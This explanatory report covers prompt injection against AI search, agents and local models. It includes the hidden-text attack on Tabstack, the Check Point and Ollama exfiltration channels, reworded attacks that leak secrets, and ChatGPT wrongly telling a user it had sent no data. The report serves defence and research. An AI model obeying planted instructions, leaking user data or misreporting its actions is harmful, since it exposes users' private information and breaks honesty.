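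Users of cheaper models may face more risk without knowing it, but price is an unreliable guide. The attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.5% of cases and against the larger Sonnet in none, but they succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2%. A written warning to examine sources carefully lowered the success rate for all three models that received one, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 31.4% to 24.6%) and MiniMax M2.7 (from 17.4% to 6.1%).

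All of these rates assume that the model finds the planted pages. The researchers' software placed them among the top results of the model's first search, but a real attacker would have to get them ranked that high. SearchGEO measures only whether the model accepts the claims it reads, not the other steps between a hostile page and harm. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

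### One unreliable page among real ones

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of harm with a weaker attacker. They added one unreliable page to the end of a list of genuine search results. They ran 300 test cases on 17 models in three types of search software. The cases were split equally among hidden instructions, harmful advice, biased content, advertising and misinformation.

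Success rates ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already succeeded against a small model, Qwen3 8B. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but are a poor guide to how often search misleads people. The models are also from 2025.

In the simplest software, which runs one search and hands the results to the model, misinformation again succeeded more often than hidden instructions, with average success rates of 73% and 55%. When the software let GPT-5 choose its own searches, no hidden instructions succeeded, but some of the other kinds of content still did.

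More searching usually helped, because the model could find pages that contradicted the bad one. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 90.5% in the simplest software to 57.4% in a research program that searched repeatedly. Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the prompt did little. A separate check that removed suspicious pages before the model saw them cut the attack success rate by about half, even though the checker was also GPT-4.1-mini. So the model could recognise some of these pages when that was its only task, but still relied on them when answering a question.

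Dong and colleagues also looked at ordinary search results with nothing planted. About 4% of the top results for typical questions came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. They then asked Qwen3 8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search, and its answer flipped in 46 cases. Often it was more likely to accept a risky or unproven treatment after reading personal stories. A larger model might have flipped less, but many people run models of this size at home.

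### Who plants content for chatbots

Political groups have planted web pages for chatbots for at least two years. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, found that leading chatbots repeated stories from a network of fake local news sites about a third of the time, sometimes citing the sites as authorities. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, ran the network. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots on claims from Pravda, a Russian network that NewsGuard says was designed to infect AI models. The chatbots failed to counter the claims 24% of the time, counting refusals as failures.

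Planted claims work best on topics with few other sources. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give wrong information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reports. When Russia shelled the monastery in June 2026, Russian outlets blamed Ukraine, but the attack on a World Heritage Site was widely reported, and all six chatbots rejected the false version. A chatbot may find no correction to a rumour about a minor official or a small company.

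Planting product recommendations has similar economics. The scan of Common Crawl showed that some site owners already plant instructions that promote a product, but SearchGEO's results suggest that fake reviews would work better. Chen and colleagues note that commercial services now make it cheaper to get a page in front of AI systems, and they cite earlier research in which specially written pages swayed the choices of live AI search engines. Their own test didn't use a live product, so it can't show how many of the recommendations people receive today are planted.

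Dong and colleagues report that a developer lost about $2,500 after asking ChatGPT for help with some code. ChatGPT's search found a scam page on GitHub, and the code it gave him exposed the private key to his funds. He ran the code himself, so blocking ChatGPT's outbound channels would not have protected him.

### Relevant pages can weaken refusals

Search can also make a model more willing to help with a harmful request, even when the page it finds argues against it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open-weight models requests they should refuse. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help). The average score rose from 1.80 without a web page to 2.25 when the models first fetched a page that warned against the activity.

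Pages on unrelated subjects had no such effect. The researchers think that a relevant page, whatever its message, activates what the model already knows about the subject. As evidence, they found that the harmful details in the answers often did not appear on the page. For example, Qwen2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat until it had read a guide to evacuating a building.

The effect was much smaller in most of the hosted models tested. Scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, but by about 0.4 and 0.6 points for two Gemini models. The eight open-weight models have 3 to 32 billion parameters, a size people commonly run on their own machines. Adding a search tool to one of them is likely to make its answers more current and its refusals somewhat weaker.

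## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: switching the connections off

Live web access lets outsiders influence a model's answers and can also let them take the user's data. Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting in ChatGPT, mainly protects against data theft. It partly isolates ChatGPT by closing or narrowing most of the routes by which data could reach someone else. The model still runs on OpenAI's servers and can still use the user's uploaded files and memories.

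OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on four of its plans, including ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers manage themselves.

### What the mode turns off

The table follows OpenAI's help page as it stood in late October 2026. The detail about synced data comes from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, published in June.

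| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be missing or out of date |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but it can still generate them |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | No network access, even if the user would approve it |
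| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but it can analyse files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections; data already synced to ChatGPT can stay available |
| Apps in workspaces that an organisation manages | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Memory, uploads, shared links, use of chats for training | No change |
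| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

A cached page is a copy that OpenAI stored earlier. When ChatGPT opens one, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker can't read stolen data from a server log. The other restrictions also address methods used in known leaks. ShadowLeak, for example, needed Deep Research and a live page request, and Lockdown Mode removes both. EchoLeak sent data out of Copilot through an image.

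The mode doesn't change what OpenAI receives or keeps, so a court order like the one in 2025 could cover these chats too.

Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, but this creates a risk because memory keeps working. ChatGPT might save a detail from a protected chat and later use it in a chat with live web access. Users who want to prevent this also have to turn off memory.

In a managed workspace, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every app, because some people need them for their work. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. OpenAI advises them not to enable untrusted apps, and not to let even trusted apps make changes that an outsider might see. For example, an assistant that can edit a shared document could write a confidential price into it, where anyone with access could read it. Reading from a trusted app is less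 likely to leak data, but it can bring more sensitive data into the context window. Two employees with Lockdown Mode on may therefore have quite different protection.

### Which step of an attack the mode blocks

Lockdown Mode works by fixed rules, whereas most defences against prompt injection depend on a person or system recognising hostile text. If a hidden instruction leads the model to try to open an attacker's address, the software blocks the request, whatever the instruction says. OpenAI calls such rules "deterministic", and it disabled some features completely because it could not give strong guarantees of this kind for them.

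Lockdown Mode mainly lowers the last factor in the three-factor chain, the chance that a channel is open. It may also lower the first slightly, since a new hostile page might not be in the cache yet. But an uploaded file can still contain hostile text. The mode doesn't change the middle factor, the chance that the model follows the hostile text.

In the earlier invented example, an organisation's assistants obeyed two hostile pages a week, and each time data leaked because a channel was always open. If fixed rules closed the channel in 99 of every 100 cases, the organisation would expect about one leak a year. If they closed it every time, there would be no leaks, but the assistants would still obey two hostile pages a week.

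Those two pages could still spoil an answer. Suppose the purchasing manager turns on Lockdown Mode, uploads the confidential contract and asks ChatGPT to compare it with the rival's prices. If OpenAI saved the rival's page while it contained a hidden instruction to favour the rival, the cached copy may contain it too. The model could then follow the instruction without contacting anyone and give the manager a biased comparison.

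### Whether ordinary users need it

OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as a setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote on its help page in June that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", but that its effects could grow as attackers improved. By late October, OpenAI had replaced that answer and described prompt injection as a "known security risk" for AI systems that process untrusted content.

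Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode when it reached personal accounts, including free ones. He particularly liked that its rules don't rely on another AI system, which a clever attack could also fool. But he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data.

This inference is reasonable, although OpenAI does protect ordinary chats, for instance by checking the addresses that ChatGPT opens. If those protections gave the same guarantees as Lockdown Mode, OpenAI would have little reason to disable so many useful features. OpenAI also acknowledged at the launch that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

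The two positions are compatible. The default settings may be adequate for most people, even if a determined attacker could get through, because most people are unlikely to face one. The low number of data-stealing instructions in Common Crawl suggests as much. The Decoder calls the mode a band-aid because models still follow hidden instructions. They do, but stopping data from leaving is valuable even if that flaw remains.

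OpenAI introduced **Elevated Risk labels** alongside Lockdown Mode to warn users about certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer grants internet access, with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that better safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use. The labels don't block anything, so a developer who turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT still has to restrict Codex separately. The Codex settings include an allow-list for this.

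### Fixed rules tested against the model's judgement

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) compared defences that restrict what a system can do with defences that rely on the model to recognise an attack. They gave an agent a made-up secret, told it to protect the secret, and asked it to summarise a web page. They also gave it a dummy tool for sending data to a web address, which only recorded what the agent tried to send. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean version of the page and leaked it when it read the hostile version.

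GPT-4o leaked nothing in response to ten fairly obvious kinds of attack. The researchers then reworded one of them so that sending the secret looked like a routine technical step, without changing what the agent would do. Across eight versions, GPT-4o leaked the secret 40% of the time, and two versions worked every time. Five of the six models tested were much more vulnerable to the reworded attacks than to the obvious ones.

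Whether an attack succeeded depended heavily on its exact wording. One type of attack worked from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on how the researchers paraphrased it. An attacker who tried three of those paraphrases would have had about a 96% chance of at least one working. But inventing a new attack was harder, and 13 new ideas failed in all 130 trials.

The researchers compared several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

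| Defence | Reworded attacks that leaked the secret |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.2% |
| Page text in a separate, labelled part of the input | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, extra training to ignore injected instructions | 32.5% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

The first three rates show that neither labels nor SecAlign came close to stopping the leaks, but they aren't evidence that either defence made matters worse, because results could vary by about 13 percentage points between runs of the same test. SecAlign blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, so the researchers had apparently installed it correctly, but it didn't protect the agent against these less obvious requests.

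The allow-list let the agent send data only to one trusted address. The 0% result follows from how the researchers defined a leak in this test, since the agent could leak the secret only by sending it somewhere else. Still, no wording can get around such a rule, as long as the trusted address is safe. The drawback is that the agent can't send anything to a legitimate address that is missing from the list.

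The other successful design used a planner that held the secret and chose the action without seeing the web page, and a reader that summarised the page without having the secret. Hostile text could therefore distort the summary, but it could not direct the planner or make the reader reveal the secret. The summaries named the page's main subjects in nine of ten clean runs. Rahman and Kim report no leaks in 210 trials, but also mention one slip by the planner in 100 runs, which doesn't fit that count.

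ChatGPT's separate browsing model used a similar idea, but Tenable still extracted data because ChatGPT read the browsing model's answer and then acted on it. The new test didn't include this step because it ended after a single decision. Its task also didn't require the planner to know what the page contained. An agent that must read a page before deciding what to do next is harder to split this way, and the researchers expect it to lose more of its usefulness.

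Defences that relied on a model's judgement sometimes worked well but were fragile. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to reveal the secret in any form, it stopped leaking. When they removed that general phrase and kept only a list of forbidden actions, it leaked in 39 of 80 trials. A separate model that only had to spot hostile pages caught all 80 and raised no false alarms, but the researchers had told it exactly what kind of instruction to look for.

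A filter on outgoing data had a similar weakness. The first version searched for the secret itself and missed most disguised copies. An improved version caught every disguise that Rahman and Kim had prepared it for, but missed a new one in every trial. An allow-list avoids this problem because it checks where data is going, so it doesn't need to recognise the secret.

These findings support the principle behind Lockdown Mode, although the experiments didn't test the mode. The leak rates are weaker evidence about current products, because GPT-4o and the small open-weight models are old.

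The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, and it leaked in none of 48 trials. The true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%, at the 95% confidence level. They don't know whether a newer model, a filter or something else protected it. They connected no apps, and they counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply. The result suggests that ChatGPT resists these particular pages fairly well, but it doesn't answer Willison's question about determined attackers and other channels.

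### Channels missing from the list

A fixed rule protects only the channels that engineers apply it to. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point described a leak from the part of ChatGPT that runs code to analyse files. Their report, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, explains that OpenAI had designed this environment to have no direct internet access, and that ordinary attempts to reach outside servers failed. But a supporting network service still worked, and the researchers found a way to send data through it.

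The victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a malicious GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT built by someone else. In one demonstration, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, described some symptoms and received a normal-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it had not. ChatGPT gave no warning and didn't ask for approval because it operated on the assumption that the code environment could not send data out.

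Asking a chatbot whether it has leaked data is a poor way to check, because the model may not have accurate information about the network around it.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use. Lockdown Mode had been available to some organisations for a week when the fix was finished. It might not have helped them, because it still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, but Check Point's report doesn't describe a test with the mode on.

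In November 2026, Check Point reported a channel that Lockdown Mode had left open and that OpenAI had fixed in September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

A setting that isolates a chatbot can close only the channels its developer has identified. Developers keep adding features, and each one may open a channel that the setting doesn't yet cover. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, citing enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques. Physically disconnecting a machine closes all its network channels, so nobody has to identify each one. Users of a hosted product can't inspect the list of channels its settings cover, so they have to rely on the provider and outside researchers to find the gaps.

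### Similar controls from other developers

Anthropic's closest equivalent is the network setting for Claude's code environment. *Create and edit files with Claude* describes four levels of access for organisations: none, approved sources of software packages only, those sources plus chosen sites, or almost the whole internet. With access off, Claude can still run code and build spreadsheets from uploaded data. But the setting doesn't cover connectors that use MCP, a common standard for linking models to other services, so data could still leave through them. The page also gives conflicting defaults for Team accounts, off in one place and package sources only in another, so administrators should check the setting itself.

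Anthropic came to the same principle partly by seeing how users handled approval requests. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before many kinds of action, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that users paid less attention as the requests multiplied. The company then added a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks network access by default and lets Claude work freely inside it. This cut requests by 84%.

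In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out login details in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so there was little to mark it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's network access and on which files it could read would have stopped the leak.

Another incident shows how an allow-list can fail while working as designed. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, had to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. Outside researchers reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to that address, but into an account the attacker controlled. The software let the files through because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request came from the user's session. It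 now describes an entry on an allow-list as a "capability grant", because approving an address approves everything that someone can do there. The allow-list in Rahman and Kim's experiment did not have this weakness because its one trusted address did not belong to anyone hostile and offered no other accounts.

Microsoft gives organisations narrower controls. Administrators can decide which users and groups may use web search in Copilot, and Microsoft logs each search query so administrators can trace it to the prompt. Users have their own switch for web content, which Microsoft extended to more versions of Copilot in July 2026. Turning web content off keeps confidential words out of search queries but does not close other channels, such as the one EchoLeak used.

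Google relies more on detection in Gemini for Workspace, its office software. If Gemini finds suspicious content in an email or file, Google may leave that content out, warn the user, or refuse to answer. This keeps useful connections open and can protect the accuracy of an answer, which Lockdown Mode doesn't do. But it works only when the system recognises the attack, which Microsoft's classifiers failed to do with EchoLeak.

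## The same weakness in a web agent and in an offline writing aid

Someone who doesn't want to depend on a provider's controls can run the model on their own machine. In June 2026 Brave published attacks on two products to show that running a model locally doesn't prevent indirect prompt injection. Tabstack is a hosted service from Mozilla that lets AI agents browse the web. Cotypist is a Mac program that uses a local model to suggest the user's next words in most applications.

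Brave sells a competing browser, and Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes Brave's plans for an assistant that, much like Tabstack, browses the web for the user. The company therefore has an interest in how people see the risks of rival products, but both makers confirmed that its account of the attacks was accurate.

### The two attacks

The researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a web page on which they had hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions were to open a form, enter the conversation history and submit it, with a promise that the response would be the summary. The agent opened the form, which was on a site the researchers controlled, and submitted the user's message and the rest of the conversation. It never summarised the page. Its working notes show that it treated the hidden instructions as part of the task. Developers could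 write their own limits on the agent's behaviour, but this setting was off by default.

In the Cotypist test, the researchers put an instruction in a document on the Mac. When the user typed about the weather in London, the program suggested "BANANA" as the next word. Brave also writes that planted text made Cotypist suggest the user's login details, but later in the same article it calls this a risk. The evidence for leaked credentials is weaker because the published example shows only the "BANANA" suggestion.

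| | Tabstack | Cotypist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the model runs | Remote servers | The user's Mac |
| Who could insert text | Anyone able to write on a page the agent opens | Anyone who wrote part of a document the user is working in |
| Did the model obey? | Yes, at every step | Yes, it changed its suggestion |
| What it could do next | Visit other sites, fill in forms and submit them | Suggest words |
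| Did a person have to approve? | No | Yes, by pressing Tab |
| The maker's response | Confirmed the flaw in one day and fixed it in 19 | Confirmed the problem in one day; Brave reported no fix when it published days later |

Cotypist may also read text that strangers send. According to Cotypist's *What happens on your Mac, stays on your Mac*, the program reads the field the user is typing in and, with permission, the visible text around it, such as an email the user is answering. It recognises this surrounding text from an image of the screen, so it would probably miss white text on a white background. macOS keeps it from reading password fields, and it ignores password managers. Cotypist could therefore suggest a password only if the password were somewhere else, such as in an ordinary note.

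Suppose the purchasing manager uses Cotypist to answer an email from the rival supplier while the confidential contract is open beside it. A line in the rival's email might lead Cotypist to suggest the current unit price. The price would reach the rival only if the manager pressed Tab and sent the reply. Needing the manager's approval makes this much safer than Tabstack's automatic form, although someone who accepts suggestions all day may not read each one carefully.

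### How Mozilla limited the damage

Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* explains that the company assumed injected text would sometimes fool the model, and tried to keep those mistakes from leaking data. Its engineers added a check between the agent's decisions and the browser. The agent can still use search boxes, date pickers and similar controls, but can submit them only to the site it is already on. It can't fill in free-text or sensitive fields by itself, or submit a form containing data that nobody approved. A developer can exempt trusted sites from these limits or switch the limits off altogether.

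These rules should stop the attack Brave demonstrated, and Brave verified the fix. They seem to help less when the user starts on the attacker's site, because a search box there can send its contents to the same site. Mozilla also treats an address supplied by the developer's software as consent to interact with that site. A web address can also carry data out, but Mozilla's post describes no similar check on the addresses the agent opens.

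Mozilla also wraps text from the web in tags that mark it as external. It calls this boundary structural and not learned, but the model's response to the tags is learned. Ye and colleagues found that models often gave more weight to a passage's style than to its tag, so the check on forms is the more dependable part of the fix.

### Whether location matters

Brave claims that indirect prompt injection does not depend on where the model runs. Its tests show that such attacks are possible in both places, but can't show that the attacks are equally likely, because the two products used different models, software and tasks.

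There is other evidence that they are possible. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that researchers made Apple's on-device model produce a result they chose in 76 of 100 tests, before Apple strengthened its defences in iOS and macOS 26.4.

A model should be about equally likely to follow a planted instruction on a laptop and in a data centre if the model file and context window are the same. But moving the model can change the software around it, including how that software prepares the text given to the model.

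*Prompt injection*, an advice page from the makers of the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes how some programs for running models at home or at work treat characters in a web page as real role tags. Text in the page can then pass as a message from the user or the operator. OpenAI and Anthropic remove such characters from incoming requests, and OpenClaw removes them from outside text before passing it to a model. People who assemble their own tools may not have this protection.

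The main advantage of a local model is still that no provider holds a copy of the text. Cotypist's maker says the program never sends the user's writing to its servers, although by default it sends anonymous usage statistics and crash reports.

Local programs also often have fewer abilities, as Cotypist does, but their makers choose those limits. A hosted autocomplete tool could be just as limited, and a local agent with a browser could fill in the attacker's form as Tabstack did.

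### When a local model's output leaks data

PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* (August 2026) argues that data usually leaks after the model has written its answer, when other software displays the answer or acts on it. If a chat window loads an image from an address containing private data, the data leaks wherever the model runs. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors companies' AI suppliers for such flaws, so it benefits when customers worry about them. Still, it gives a good example in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

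PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes a user who asks Ollama's desktop app for help with an online guide that contains an instruction in tiny white letters. In one attack, the model followed this instruction by writing HTML, the code of web pages, which the app ran instead of displaying as text. A website controlled by the researchers then covered the whole window and recorded the login details the user typed into it. The fake page was still there after the user quit and reopened the app.

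PromptArmor also found three ways to take data without the user clicking or approving anything. The app could load an image, load other outside content through HTML, or open a web address through its search tool. In the last case, the model added text from the user's uploaded documents to the attacker's address, and the researchers read it in their server's log. PromptArmor told Ollama about the flaws in December 2025 and wrote four more times. It published the flaws on 28 May 2026 after receiving no reply.

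The search-tool attack illustrates the EFF's warning about local models with web tools. The EFF still considers local models generally the most private option, and lists Ollama among the programs for running them.

PromptArmor supports its argument with a list of 20 flaws it found in AI products, and says that none came from where the model ran. By its descriptions, nine involved a window that displayed the model's output unsafely and ten involved missing or faulty approval steps, with one product counted in both groups. The other two involved a faulty network restriction and an unsafe way of starting a browser agent. Nearly all the products are hosted services, so the list can't show whether local software has such flaws more or less often. It does show how many leaks could remain if an organisation replaced the model but kept the same application.

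PromptArmor calls unsafe handling of output the root cause of this kind of theft, whereas Brave blames the mixing of instructions and outside text in the context window. The theft needs both, but output handling is easier to fix. Ollama could display HTML as plain text or block the network requests it triggers. Similar measures would not have stopped Cotypist's banana, which did not depend on sending data out.

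### Small local models and large hosted ones

Small local models often follow planted instructions at higher rates than the best hosted models do, but their size explains only part of the difference. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on compliance documents and reported one of the widest gaps. Three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed the attacks in 84% to 90% of cases, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer hosted model.

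Other tests found a smaller gap or none. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a program or organising files. The researchers hid instructions in the files and other text that the agent would read, and another AI model judged whether these instructions had influenced the agent's actions. They ran the seven open-weight models on a local server and reached the other 12 through their providers. The table shows the open-weight models and six of the hosted ones.

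| Model | Where it ran | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | Local | 10.4% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Local | 13.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Local | 18.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Local | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Local | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Local | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | 8.4% | 75.0% |
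| GPT-5 Nano | Hosted | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Hosted | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Hosted | 41.9% | 92.5% |

The local models averaged 20.2% and the hosted models 20.7%. The hosted average excludes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was low because a spending limit cut its runs short. On a stricter measure that counted only attacks that left concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed password, the local models did slightly better, at 13.1% against 17.3%.

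A weak model may look safer than it is, because it can fail at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's. GPT-5, by contrast, often treated planted instructions as necessary steps and carried them out, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. The comparison also omits GPT-6 and Claude 5 models. Given Sonnet 5's result on compliance documents, the gap between a small local model and today's best hosted ones is probably larger than in these averages.

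### Size, training and surrounding software

Larger models do not always resist attacks better than smaller ones from the same family. In *INFUSE*, the larger Llama and Gemma models did resist better. The reverse was true for Qwen, although its 4B model belongs to a newer generation than its 14B and 32B models. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the attack success rate was 47.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 42.5% for a compressed version of the 14B model. The rate was 27.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the smaller Qwen and equally accurate on clean prompts. The paper suggests that differences in training or in how the software lays out a conversation may explain the gap.

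*RIPA* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that Llama 3.3 70B obeyed every kind of attack in all 100 runs. The much smaller Llama 3 8B never obeyed a direct order to ignore its instructions, but it always obeyed when the attack used line breaks or template text. All of these models ran on providers' servers, so location does not explain the difference.

In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, larger Claude models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. But across all 13 models, the link between general ability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more than its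 ability. They tested no model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) also found that attacks had similar success rates on models from the same company. They almost never worked on models from OpenAI, Google or Amazon. xAI's models were the most vulnerable, followed by Qwen's and Meta's. This ranking may not last, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the worst result in the competition.

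*TRACER* (2026) gives more direct evidence for training. It trained small models to ignore instructions in outside text. After one round of training, a 7-billion-parameter model obeyed 9.4% of attacks on average, which was better than the best 3-billion-parameter version. Size still helped, but even a model small enough to run at home became fairly resistant.

Changing the surrounding software can matter as much as changing the model. In *TRACER*, the wording that introduced the outside text changed the attack success rate by 22 to 25 percentage points for three small models from other families. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated 456 successful attacks with the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original software too, since Dziemian and colleagues found that successful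 attacks often didn't work again on the same model. The drop therefore overstates the effect of the new software.

People who run local models can make some of these changes themselves. On tasks where *INFUSE*'s attacks had worked best, explicit instructions to ignore commands in outside text cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. For Qwen3 4B, the rate fell to 1.4%. The same instructions made Gemma 3 12B noticeably worse at its tasks. The attacks came from a fixed set, and Rahman and Kim's tests suggest that an attacker who reworded them to suit the defence would probably do better. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can also download it and practise in private.

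Khodayari and colleagues tested models on real injections from the web. Across all four page formats, small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of trials, compared with 1.2% for large open-weight models and 0.6% for medium-sized and closed ones. Small models also flagged the injection in only 4.8% of trials, compared with 25.1% for closed models, so their users are less likely to learn that a page contained one.

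OpenClaw advises against using small or old models for agents that have tools or read mail from strangers. It says they are usually fine for private chat with trusted text and no tools. If a small model has to do more, it recommends read-only tools, strict allow-lists, and no web access unless the user closely controls what the model reads. Cotypist also uses a small model. Its developer wrote on the product-launch site Product Hunt that the default is Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which needs only about 1 GB of active memory. Such a model may be fairly easy to steer, but in Cotypist it can only suggest text.

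## Local models that outsiders can reach

The attacks on Tabstack and Cotypist worked through text that the model read. If a local model accepts connections from the internet, a stranger can use it directly. On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers running Ollama, the program whose desktop app PromptArmor attacked. More than half showed signs that outsiders had already accessed them, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

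### How an Ollama server ends up on the internet

Ollama lets other programs send prompts to its models through an API. After a normal installation, the API accepts connections only from the same computer. It has no login, which is reasonable as long as only the owner's programs can connect.

Exposure usually starts when someone wants to use the model from a second device. Suppose the purchasing manager's firm rents a cloud server and installs Ollama there so that the whole office can share one model. The manager's laptop can't connect until somebody changes the address on which Ollama listens. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that tutorials routinely recommend the value 0.0.0.0. With that value, Ollama accepts connections from every network the machine is on, which normally includes the internet if the rented server has a public address. The manager wouldn't notice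 the exposure, because the model still works as intended.

Docker, a program that runs software in self-contained packages, can have the same effect without any change to Ollama's settings, because the command in Ollama's Docker instructions opens the API on all the machine's network connections. Cornelißen warns that blocking the API in ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't prevent this, because Docker routes traffic around that firewall.

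Home users have some extra protection because most home routers reject connections that no device inside the home requested. The owner would normally also have to configure the router to let outsiders reach the model.

### How many servers are open

The largest recent scan is *Silent Brothers*, by the internet-scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. It recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that China had a little over 30% of them and that the United States, Germany and France were also near the top.

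Those servers were not all open at once. More than a third of the hosts appeared in the data only once, while 13% of them accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. The count also depends heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues scanned IPv4, the internet's older address system, almost every day for a year and found about 13,000 open addresses on an average day, but more than ten times as many over the whole year. An independent count, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, used the search engine Shodan.

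| Count | Period | Open Ollama servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 in total |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total |
| Xu and colleagues | Average day in the same year | 13,254 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | One search in April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The Shodan search found only 1,139 servers when Cisco's researchers ran it in September 2025. Its author attributes some, but not all, of the 22-fold increase since then to better indexing. Better indexing probably explains most of the increase, because Xu and colleagues' daily count started at more than 10,000 and grew by only 53% in a year.

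According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that counts of exposed servers should leave out likely decoys, which are fake servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Other counts may include many decoys, so Rapid7's lower figure doesn't prove that owners have since closed their servers.

Other programs besides Ollama have this problem. Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses that accept requests). Only 2% of them had a login at the web address.

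### What a stranger can do with the server

Anyone who reaches the API can run the owner's models for free. SentinelLABS expects criminals to use them for spam, phishing and disinformation, because no provider monitors for abuse. The owner pays for the electricity and may notice only that the model has become slow.

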